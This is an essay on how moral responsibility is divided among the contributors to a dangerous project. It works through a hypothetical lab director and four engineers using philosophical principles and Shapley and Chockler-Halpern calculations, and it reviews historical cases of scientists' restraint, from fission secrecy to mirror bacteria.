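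A party may also vote while intending to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues think it might be fair to exclude such a party, but exclusion would not stop it from going ahead. Holding the project back requires all five laboratories, so a conditional pledge among them would never take effect if one refused to sign. Races between AI companies raise the same difficulty. The other four laboratories would need an outside limit that binds the fifth. National law may not be enough if the laboratories are in different countries, because the government most optimistic about the project can allow it.

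The main objection to the principle of conformity is that people who defied the majority have often done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not clear from history that universal conformity would have made things better, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. They reply that people may remember the successes more readily than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the unilateralist’s curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it.

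Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that institutions often already deal with the problem. A researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages of testing are meant to catch such dangers. Markets even depend on innovators who back ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where the chance of disaster is small, the activity is poorly regulated or the technology is new, and he thinks future AI fits all three descriptions. By that standard, the five laboratories should worry about the curse unless someone else will check their work before the project can kill anyone.

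The principle of conformity also applies to restraint. Suppose any one of the director's four engineers could stop the project by going to the newspapers. An engineer considering this should ask why her three colleagues, who have seen the same figures, have kept quiet. If they have studied the risk and think it is small, she has reason to check her own estimate. But if they are each keeping quiet only because they expect the others to, their silence is no evidence that the project is safe.

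## How responsibility is divided among contributors

The director can cancel the project alone and no engineer can. That control is a reason to give her more of the responsibility, but there can be other reasons to give more of it to other people.

### Grounds for giving one person more

In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller calls the duty to put right a bad situation "remedial responsibility". He assigns it by looking for connections between the people in trouble and those who might help. A person may have caused the problem, be to blame for it, be able to relieve it, or belong to the same community as the victims. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he added that a person may have benefited from whatever caused the problem. One connection can be enough if nobody else has a stronger one. When several people have different connections,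 Miller offers no formula for ranking those connections and relies on judgement about the particular case.

He also points out that ability covers both how well someone can help and how much of a burden helping would be. These are separate grounds for assigning responsibility, since the strongest swimmer on a beach may be the best person to rescue someone in difficulty but also much more frightened of the water than a swimmer who is almost as good.

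Miller writes about people who are already in trouble, whereas Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) looks forward. Her main example is the sweatshop clothing industry, which millions of people keep going by ordinary buying and selling. She thinks they all share a responsibility to make it fairer, and she gives four "parameters" for working out what each should do. The first is power, which large retailers have because they can change conditions in the factories. The second is privilege, which shoppers have because they enjoy cheap clothes and could change their habits without much hardship. The third is collective ability, which unions and churches have because they are already organised. The fourth is interest. Sweatshop workers have the most to gain from change, and well-meaning outsiders may get things wrong without them.

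To see how far such grounds agree, suppose the newest of the director's four engineers has worked out that the risk is 10% but hasn't told anyone yet. Another is the safety officer, a third is a senior engineer everyone trusts, and the fourth has a good job offer elsewhere. An outside investor will take most of the profit.

| Ground | Whom it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | The director | The project was her idea and cannot run without her |
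| Control | The director | She can cancel it alone |
| Role | The safety officer | Raising the alarm is part of her job |
| Knowledge | The newest engineer | She worked out the risk |
| Benefit | The investor | He will take most of the profit |
| Ability to persuade | The senior engineer | Her colleagues trust her judgement |
| Low cost of acting | The fourth engineer | She has another job to go to |

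In many real projects, the person in charge also has the most relevant role and gains the most, so several of these grounds apply to the same person. The hardest conflict is between knowledge and control. If responsibility depended only on knowledge, the newest engineer, who knows of the danger, would have most of the duty to prevent deaths that she cannot prevent by herself, whereas if it depended only on control, the director would have the whole duty while knowing nothing of the danger.

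Giving contributors different tasks makes more sense than giving them different amounts of the same duty. The newest engineer must first explain her figures to the people who can act on them, because nobody else can do anything until she has. The director must then cancel the project. If the director ignores the warning, the engineer has done what her special knowledge required, but she still has the same reasons as her colleagues to refuse to take part.

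Roles can divide tasks in advance only if they are well designed. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a role's responsibilities should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A safety officer's role fails the last test if the director also holds the officer to a launch date. Even a well-designed role does not relieve everyone else of responsibility. If the safety officer says nothing about a danger, an engineer who knows about it cannot excuse her own silence by saying that safety is someone else's job.

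### Responsibility and influence

Persson and Hedlund took five principles from the debate about climate change and asked what each would imply for guiding the development of AI. Under the effectiveness principle, responsibility goes to whoever would do the job best, which points to large companies, powerful governments and international organisations. The ability principle has similar implications, and ability also limits what every other principle can require, since "ought" implies "can". But abilities can change. If there is a good reason for someone to have more responsibility, she may have a duty to learn what she needs to know, and others may have a duty to help her.

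Desert usually concerns what people have already done. Persson and Hedlund make it forward-looking by applying it to the creation of risks and possible benefits, so that those who work on AI bear the most responsibility. For the director and her engineers, this version of desert is much the same as contribution.

Equality and need can each support more than one way of dividing responsibility. Equality might mean giving everyone the same responsibility, which Persson and Hedlund think is unachievable while people differ so much in money, power and knowledge. It might instead mean dividing responsibility to spread AI's risks and benefits as evenly as possible. They interpret need as vulnerability to AI's effects. Writers on climate change often treat need as a reason to ask less of poor countries. Persson and Hedlund hesitate to ask less of people vulnerable to AI, because people with no responsibility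 for its development may also get no influence over it.

This worry comes from their main finding, that responsibility requires matching influence. They imagine an annual meeting that makes an organisation's board responsible for keeping the finances in order but forbids it to make any economic decisions. The safety officer would be in the same position if she could not delay the start of the project. The director would have to give her that power or accept that safety remained the director's responsibility.

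Responsibility may require influence, but people can have influence without responsibility. The 1,000 people at risk could have a vote on the project without having any duty to stop it. That would address both Persson and Hedlund's worry about need and the worry of specialists surveyed in 2026 about burdening the people whom AI might harm. Persson and Hedlund acknowledge the related danger that giving the most responsibility to the most capable people will also give more influence to those who already have the most.

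The paper examines only whether each of the five principles can apply to AI, not which one is correct. But in its analysis, the most clearly forward-looking principles all give people who build a risky technology more responsibility for it than people who merely live with it.

### Calculating shares

None of these principles quantifies how much more responsible the director is than an engineer. Game theorists and computer scientists have devised measures that do, but these mostly measure control.

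The best-known method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses it to divide a group's blame among its members. In the director's case, suppose all five people are willing to take part and then change their minds one at a time, in random order. In every possible order, one person's refusal stops the project. A person's Shapley value is the proportion of orders in which her refusal is the one that stops it.

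The director's refusal stops the project unless three engineers have already refused. The director is decisive if she comes first, second or third, which happens in 3/5 of the orders, so her value is 0.6. An engineer's refusal is decisive only if she comes third and the two people before her are both engineers. She comes third in 1/5 of the orders, and the director comes after her in half of those, so each engineer's value is 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.1. The five values add to 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.

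The general formula gives the same answer by counting groups. For each group that includes a person, it multiplies what she adds to that group by (*s* − 1)!(*n* − *s*)!/*n*!, where *s* is the size of the group and *n* is the total number of people, and then adds the results. An engineer makes the difference in three groups, the trios of engineers that include her. Each has a weight of 2! × 2!/5!, or 1/30, so her share is 3/30, or 0.1.

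Friedenberg and Halpern defend this division with three requirements. The shares must add up to the group's whole blame, people's names must not affect their shares, and someone who adds more to every group's blame in one case than in another must not get a smaller share in the first case. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern base a person's degree of responsibility on *k*, the smallest number of other people who would have to change their choices before hers became decisive. Her degree is 1/(*k* + 1). When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, any of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so each of them has a degree of 1. According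 to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

If all five people take part in the project, the director could stop it without anyone else changing course, so her *k* is 0 and her degree of responsibility is 1. An engineer's refusal would stop it only if two of her colleagues also refused, so her *k* is 2 and her degree is 1/3.

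These degrees add up to 2⅓. They need not add up to 1, because each measures how close one person is to being decisive, and several people can be decisive at once. If the project needed all five people, each would have a degree of 1, for a total of 5, but a Shapley value of 0.2.

The two measures also respond differently when some of the engineers refuse.

| Engineers still taking part | Shapley value: director | Shapley value: each of these engineers | Degree of responsibility: director | Degree of responsibility: each of these engineers |
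|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

After two engineers refuse, the director's Shapley value falls from 0.6 to 0.33, although she has done nothing to justify the reduction and can cancel the project as easily as before. The Shapley value is therefore a poor measure of how strong her duty is. Chockler and Halpern's measure works better here because her degree of responsibility stays at 1 while the remaining engineers' duty becomes more pressing.

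The Shapley value is more useful for dividing the cost of stopping a project, because people can pay a tenth of that cost but can't refuse a tenth of the project. Suppose three of the four engineers refuse and lose €60,000 each. If the director and all four engineers shared the €180,000 in proportion to their original Shapley values, the director would pay €108,000 and each engineer €18,000, including the one who kept her job. The three who refused would each get €42,000 back.

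The six-to-one ratio is open to dispute even as a way of sharing costs. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) describes an alternative called average participation. For each group that could have prevented the harm, this method splits the blame equally among the members who can make a difference, then averages the results over all possible groups. In the director's case, she receives 0.2 of the blame and each engineer about 0.12, a ratio of less than two to one. About a third of the blame goes to nobody, because ten of the 31 possible groups could not have stopped the project. Anyone who insists that the shares add up to one will reject this method, but that requirement makes more sense for dividing a bill than for assigning a duty.

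Chockler and Halpern's measure has its own problems. Suppose one person leaves 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another leaves 100 pounds, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, though the first seems more responsible. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the contributions, which would change the degrees to 0.9 and 0.1. The degrees can also depend on how one describes people's options. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) compares a voter who controls 1,000 votes with a voter who controls one. If the first must cast all her votes the same way, the second can never be decisive and has a degree of 0. If she may split them, a single change by her could make his vote decisive, and his degree rises to 1/2.

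The Shapley value and the degree of responsibility, as calculated here, do not depend on what people know, what they would lose by refusing or what they intend. An engineer who thinks she is designing a water pump gets the same numbers as one who has read the risk report, and a director who wants the 1,000 people dead gets the same numbers as one who would be horrified if they died. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that they leave out intentions and say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility".

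### Allowing for beliefs, costs and uncertainty

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given her beliefs when she acts. Suppose only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

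An engineer can work out her degree of blame before the project starts. As before, the director is willing and each of the other three engineers refuses with probability *r*. If the engineer takes part, her degree of responsibility for the project running will be 1 if one colleague joins her, 1/2 if two do and 1/3 if all three do. Her degree of blame is therefore

3*r*²(1−*r*) + ½ × 3*r*(1−*r*)² + ⅓ × (1−*r*)³.

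This is 0.60 when *r* is 0.5 and still 0.34 when *r* is 0.01. Unlike her chance of being pivotal, it does not fall to almost zero when all her colleagues are eager to take part. Both figures are for the project. For the deaths, they would be a tenth as large, since only one run in ten kills anyone.

Chockler and Halpern add that it may be fairer to judge blame by what a person ought to have believed than by what they did believe. They imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. He is blameless if judged by what he believed, but the danger was well documented and he could have checked.

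In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and no one's choice alone makes a difference. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the group's blame before dividing it among the members. If a group could have lowered the probability of harm by *δ* at an extra cost of *c*, including the cost of coordinating, its blame is *δ*(*N* − *c*)/*N*, where *N* determines how much costs count. The fishermen are very much to blame as a group if they could easily have agreed on limits, but much less so if they had no common language.

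Suppose *N* is 100, cancelling would cost the director 40 and refusing would cost each engineer 10. The lowest-cost way to stop the project is for three engineers to refuse, at a total cost of 30, so the five together have a blame of 0.7 if it runs. The Shapley formula assigns 0.36 of this to the director and 0.085 to each engineer. If the engineers couldn't coordinate, the director would bear all the blame, which would total 0.6. That seems reasonable, since it would be unfair to blame the engineers for failing to organise when they couldn't.

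The way costs affect blame is more troubling. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven that votes down a good bill. Two members who voted no had the same beliefs, but one would have lost less by switching her vote, so her blame is 0.120 and the other's is 0.073. Reducing blame in this way is plausible if switching would have meant losing a home, but much less so if the loss is a pay rise. If the director doubles everybody's pay, each engineer gives up more by refusing, and a measure that counted the rise in full would reduce her blame for accepting. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose estimate of the costs to use, so one could count only losses that a reasonable outsider would accept as an excuse.

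Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, object to another part of these calculations because they think people should not be able to escape responsibility by predicting that others will behave badly. They represent a decision as a tree of people's choices, chance events with known probabilities and events with unknown probabilities. They assign no probabilities to other people's choices. A person's responsibility then depends on how much her own choice could raise the probability of harm.

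One simple measure of this type takes the largest difference a person could make in any situation. If the director and exactly one other engineer are taking part, an engineer who joins them raises the chance of 1,000 deaths from zero to 10%. The director makes the same difference by joining when at least two engineers are taking part, so all five people score the same. This fits the idea that it is wrong for any of them to join just because the others probably will, but it doesn't reflect how much more control the director has. Her choice is decisive for 11 of the 16 combinations of choices the other four could make, while an engineer's choice is decisive for only three.

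*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (Heitzig and Hiller, 2020) lists conditions that a good measure of responsibility might meet. One is that greater uncertainty should never reduce forward-looking responsibility, because otherwise people would gain by staying ignorant. An engineer, for example, could lighten her duty by declining to read the risk report. Heitzig and Hiller also doubt that a group's responsibility is the sum of its members'. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, each may be more than half as responsible as someone who shoots alone. They tested several measures and found none clearly best. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) proves that, for backward-looking responsibility, some attractive minimum and maximum limits on a member's contribution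 cannot all hold together.

### Choosing a plan by the responsibility it might bring

A would-be participant may find a rule for deciding what to do more useful than an exact share of responsibility. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) develop such a rule, mainly for artificial agents, in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*. They distinguish three ways of being responsible for an outcome. A person is actively responsible if her actions alone guaranteed it, and passively responsible if she could have prevented it given what everyone else did. She is contributively responsible if she belonged to a group whose actions guaranteed it but would not have without hers.

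Suppose three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. None of them is actively or passively responsible, but all three are contributively responsible. If all five people take part in the director's project, only the director is passively responsible for its running, though all five are contributively responsible.

The rule is to avoid any plan that might leave you passively responsible for a bad outcome, meaning that you could have prevented it by acting differently. An engineer who refuses to take part avoids the risk of discovering that only one colleague joined her and that she could have stopped the project by refusing. Parker and colleagues prove that if everyone follows this rule, the bad outcome will not happen unless it was inevitable, even if they cannot communicate and nobody could have prevented it alone.

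Unlike a conditional pledge, this rule is one the engineers could follow without waiting for one another. But the proof holds only if everyone follows it. If the director and two engineers ignore the rule, the other two will have stayed out of the project without protecting anybody. The model also treats every possibility alike, so a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive counts as much as the director's near certainty.

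The rule is harder to apply when every option has a drawback. For example, an engineer's refusal might also delay a heart monitor that the laboratory makes. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) extends the approach to several values. The agent works out which values each strategy might make her responsible for violating, and chooses the strategy with the least bad set. She still has to decide beforehand how bad each set is, and a late heart monitor would presumably matter less than 1,000 lives.

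### Many hands

With only five people involved, even an engineer's Shapley value is a tenth. Large projects have thousands of contributors. If 1,000 people contributed equally to a project with 100 expected deaths, an equal division would assign each person a tenth of a death. With a million contributors, each share would be too small to weigh against an ordinary salary. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which a group is clearly responsible for something but it is hard to hold any member responsible for much. Porter and colleagues consider AI an especially severe case because so many people influence what a system does.

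On Chockler and Halpern's measure, a worker's degree of responsibility falls when a project has more workers than it needs, not simply when it has many. If a project needs all of its 1,000 workers, each has a degree of 1. If it needs only 600, then 400 others would have to leave before one person's departure mattered, and her degree is 1/401. A planner could therefore reduce everyone's responsibility by hiring more people than she needs, but it would be very strange if overstaffing a dangerous project made working on it less blameworthy.

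Ludwig (2019) argues in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* that each contributor's share of responsibility should not shrink as the group grows. Suppose ten men beat someone to death with equal blows, all of which are needed to kill him. If responsibility followed causal contribution, each man would be responsible for a tenth of a death, and recruiting more members would reduce each share further. But each man intended the whole death, as a lone killer would have, so Ludwig concludes that each is as responsible as one. He thinks this is still true if nine men would have been enough.

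Ludwig extends the argument to people who foresee a harm without intending it. In another of his cases, an aquarium pays ten men to fill a tank with buckets of water. They see that a toddler has fallen in but keep filling the tank, wanting only their bonus, and the child drowns. Ludwig holds each man fully responsible, and would even if they were working independently. He treats harms that are sums of smaller ones differently. If 20 bystanders each take $1,000 from an overturned security van, each is responsible for only the $1,000 he took, because he alone caused that part of the loss.

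The director's project is much more like the tank than the van, because no engineer causes a separate part of the danger. By Ludwig's reasoning, an engineer who knowingly takes part cannot claim that she imposes only a small part of a 10% risk. This conclusion is limited, because Ludwig is mainly concerned with blame for harm that has already happened, and he sets aside roles and hierarchies. If all five people are fully responsible, his argument also gives no reason to ask more of the director than of an engineer.

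Accident law can combine full responsibility with unequal shares. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover full damages from any one of several wrongdoers, who can then try to recover part of the money from the others. In the same way, each person who helps run the project might be fully answerable to the 1,000 people for the risk, while differences in control and benefit determine what the five owe one another. An engineer could then complain to the director that she was bearing too much of the responsibility, but she could not excuse herself to the people at risk by saying that her share was too small to matter.

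Some philosophers would resist dividing a group's responsibility among its members. In 1968, David Cooper compared a group's wrongdoing to a stew, whose flavour nobody can divide among the ingredients. He thought a group could be to blame in a way that its members were not. Ludwig replies that blaming only the group gives no individual a reason to change what she does. This reply is strong when the harm can still be prevented, because only individuals can refuse to take part, warn others or cancel the project.

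Ludwig's argument still assumes that people can see what they are doing together, as the men at the tank could. In a project with thousands of contributors, each may do her own job carefully and never learn how the parts combine. Perhaps nobody has calculated the 10% figure, because doing so is nobody's job. Someone then needs to have that job and enough influence to act on the answer. The director is responsible for the job until he or she appoints someone to do it.

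## What happened when scientists held back before a project began

The director and her engineers are invented, so it is easy to calculate how likely any of them is to be pivotal, but real scientists have had to guess. In at least five cases since 1939, people with the skills for a dangerous project tried to hold it back before it started or in its early stages. The results ranged from failure within weeks to a pause that apparently nobody broke.

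### Keeping fission results secret, 1939–40

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, when nobody knew how to produce one. The historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they disliked secrecy. Szilard predicted that many people would think it was too early to act until it was too late.

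By January 1939, physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow. Only two groups were testing whether a split released any neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi worked at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot led the other group in Paris. But both Fermi and the French believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question.

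That mistake made an agreement look much harder than it was. If each laboratory was 90% likely to keep its word, Joliot would have had only a 35% chance of ten others all keeping silent, compared with 90% if he had to rely only on Columbia.

Fermi's first answer to Szilard was "Nuts!" In March, after the Columbia group had detected the neutrons, he still thought scientists ought to publish, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. Bostrom and colleagues later recommended that people who lose a vote go along with the majority, as Fermi did.

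On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to ask whether Joliot would delay publication too. Under the plan, authors would still send their papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them yet. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. A group in Washington promised to cooperate, two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

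Joliot refused because he believed in open science and his group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. The French also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy, and a news report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the main result. The French called the proposal "very reasonable" but said it came too late.

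In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, Smyth gives a slightly different reason: a letter had reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans joined the agreement. In both accounts, the French thought the information was already getting out. Columbia then released its papers. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

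A second attempt to withhold results succeeded. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on reactors, and he later persuaded a graduate student to withhold a finished thesis. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but he kept it secret after a senior colleague intervened. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen instead and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

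The US government left censorship to the physicists. In June 1940 one of them, Gregory Breit, began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee could withhold a paper, but Breit expected to publish it eventually with its original date and a note praising the authors' public spirit. Within weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

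Breit's plan had two advantages over Szilard's. A few editors handled nearly all the papers, so Breit did not need a promise from every physicist. He also reduced the sacrifice involved in staying silent, which was greatest for young scientists who had not yet established their reputations. Szilard had suggested paying them extra.

These physicists held back information, though, not the weapon itself. Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, and he and Albert Einstein helped persuade the US government to support research on uranium.

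### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times more powerful. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. None of the eight members present supported such an effort. Six wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not developing the bomb. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the existing atomic bombs were enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead wanted the president to invite other nations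 to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought instruments would very probably detect a test in another country even without inspections.

The committee could only advise, and on 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the work would go on. The next day he learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had spied for the Soviet Union. Galison and Bernstein write in *In Any Light* (1989) that the case helped push Truman to order preparations for production in March, before scientists knew whether they could build the bomb.

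Scientists could still refuse to work on the hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe’s Interview (1982)* deciding in October 1949 not to take part. He told the laboratory's director that developing the bomb was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", but added that a war might change his mind. The director reported that Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely" against coming and that Julian Schwinger would not come as things stood. Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, told Web of Stories that Fermi had also refused, though Fermi later went to Los Alamos and helped with the calculations.

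Nobody organised these refusals, so they are impossible to count. In February 1950, twelve prominent physicists published an appeal asking America to promise never to use the bomb first, but they did not pledge in it to stay out of the work.

Several of the people who refused soon changed their minds. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe agreed to act as a consultant. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said he had mainly hoped to prove the bomb impossible. In early 1951, however, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that was likely to work. Bethe then thought that the United States should have the bomb first, and he led theoretical work on it at Los Alamos for more than a year. The Arms Control Association quotes another reason he gave later, that "somebody else would" have worked on it if he hadn't, and that by being there he might still be a force for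 disarmament. But he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

While he opposed the bomb, Bethe made clear that he would support the work if the Soviets might get it first. His refusal was therefore likely to last only until somebody discovered how to build the bomb, because he assumed the Soviets could make the same discovery.

It isn't clear whether the refusals delayed the project. It continued without Bethe, and the decisive idea came from two people who had never refused. Bethe testified that there had been no delay, because until 1951 more people would not have produced more progress. But he was testifying on behalf of Oppenheimer, a friend whom others accused of obstructing the bomb. The director of Los Alamos complained at the time that he could not get enough theorists, and the physicist John Wheeler started a second group at Princeton because so few would move to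 Los Alamos. With more theorists, someone might have found the working design sooner.

The best-documented harm was to the advisers. James Conant, another of the six, may have lost the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences because of his opposition. In 1952, Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and a third opponent of the bomb on the committee run out, after several scientists had written to him against Oppenheimer. Two years later, the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his position on the bomb counted against him.

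The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in autumn 1952, and the Soviet Union announced its own test the following August. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that his government would never have considered an agreement, according to Richard Garwin and Kurt Gottfried in Physics Today (2005). If so, the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed would have failed. The majority's proposal did not depend on a Soviet promise, and *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975) judged the committee's opposition "basically correct".

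### A pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s a small group of biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. An experiment proposed in the biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory would have put genetic material from a tumour virus into bacteria, and from 1971 other scientists worried that these bacteria might escape.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to assess the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, one type involved animal tumour viruses and the other would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The eleven signers, who were putting off the same experiments themselves, included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the recombinant DNA technique.

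The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that many scientists protested the pause but everyone observed it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a few people may have quietly broken it. But biologists build their careers on published results, so an experiment they couldn't publish would have brought them little reward. There is no sign that anyone used the pause to get ahead.

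In February 1975, about 150 scientists met with lawyers and others at Asilomar in California. The meeting's statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), stresses both the value of the research and its possible dangers. The participants agreed on safety guidelines under which most of the work, which had been paused for about seven months, could resume. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded.

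The scientists lost some time and attracted a public controversy they had not expected. According to Distillations, Berg said in 1977 that the pause had been right "in that time and place" but that he was not sure what he would answer if he had to do it again.

The scientists who called for the pause got what they asked for, but they had asked for much less than the opponents of the hydrogen bomb. They wanted time to make the experiments safer and expected to carry out many of them afterwards. It also helped that they had said at the start what would end the pause. One weakness was that most of the people deciding whether to resume were scientists, many of whom wanted to use the technique.

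### Refusing money for missile defence

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a defence against nuclear missiles that critics called "Star Wars". Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge against working on it. According to the American Physical Society, signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same. They called the programme ill conceived and dangerous, and said that working on it would lend it their universities' names while its supporters sought more backing in Congress.

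That second reason weakens the excuse that someone else would do the work. A less prominent laboratory might replace a signer's research, but it could not add as much to the programme's reputation.

The pledge spread quickly, reaching more than 40 campuses by October 1985, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985), and most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, John Kogut, one of its organisers, later counted nearly 7,000 signers, including almost 60% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* reported that more than 500 British scientists had made a similar promise.

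Signatures alone are weak evidence of what a profession thinks, because people may have many reasons not to sign. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, therefore paid for telephone interviews with 549 randomly chosen American physicists. Physics Today (1986) reported that the physicists opposed SDI by nearly two to one.

Yet the signers were never close to being able to stop the programme by refusing to work on it. When its managers appealed to universities in spring 1985, some 3,000 scientists enquired about research money. Government weapons laboratories could also do important parts of the work, including a proposed X-ray laser for destroying missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that both supporters and opponents said the pledge probably wouldn't stop the programme, though critics hoped it would make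 Congress less generous.

It is hard to estimate how much signers gave up, because someone whose laboratory needed the grant gave up a good deal while a physicist in an unrelated field gave up nothing. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the worry about SDI's goals but warned against restricting university research and putting pressure on colleagues. This objection is fair against a campaign that punishes people for not signing, but weaker against an individual's decision to turn down money.

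Garwin and Gottfried wrote that by 2005 there was still no effective way to defend cities against nuclear missiles. They attribute this mainly to a technical problem, which is that an attacker can overwhelm a defence with decoys for much less than the defence costs. They also say that a critical report, which Bethe and Gottfried worked on, had considerable influence in Congress. The judgement about the report concerns Gottfried's own work, but even if both judgements are right, they leave little evidence that refusing the money made the difference.

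### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each, and its proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism made from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria might be unable to infect it.

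In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 other scientists warned of this danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. They thought someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years. According to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* in The Straits Times, several had once seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds because of their own analysis.

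The scientists argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Those who had hoped to build a mirror cell gave up a goal that was still at least a decade away. Giving it up would have been much harder after ten years of grants and doctoral theses.

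Many others have since repeated the warning. In 2025 the synthetic biologist John Glass said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life would be a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) repeats the remark in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* but adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reported in June that scientists were pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

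The news site KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that in 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned that mirror cells might spread, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to stop anyone from making them, and specialists met in Singapore in September. It also reports a counterpoint from British government advisers that a mirror bacterium might escape the immune system but be less able to infect ordinary cells.

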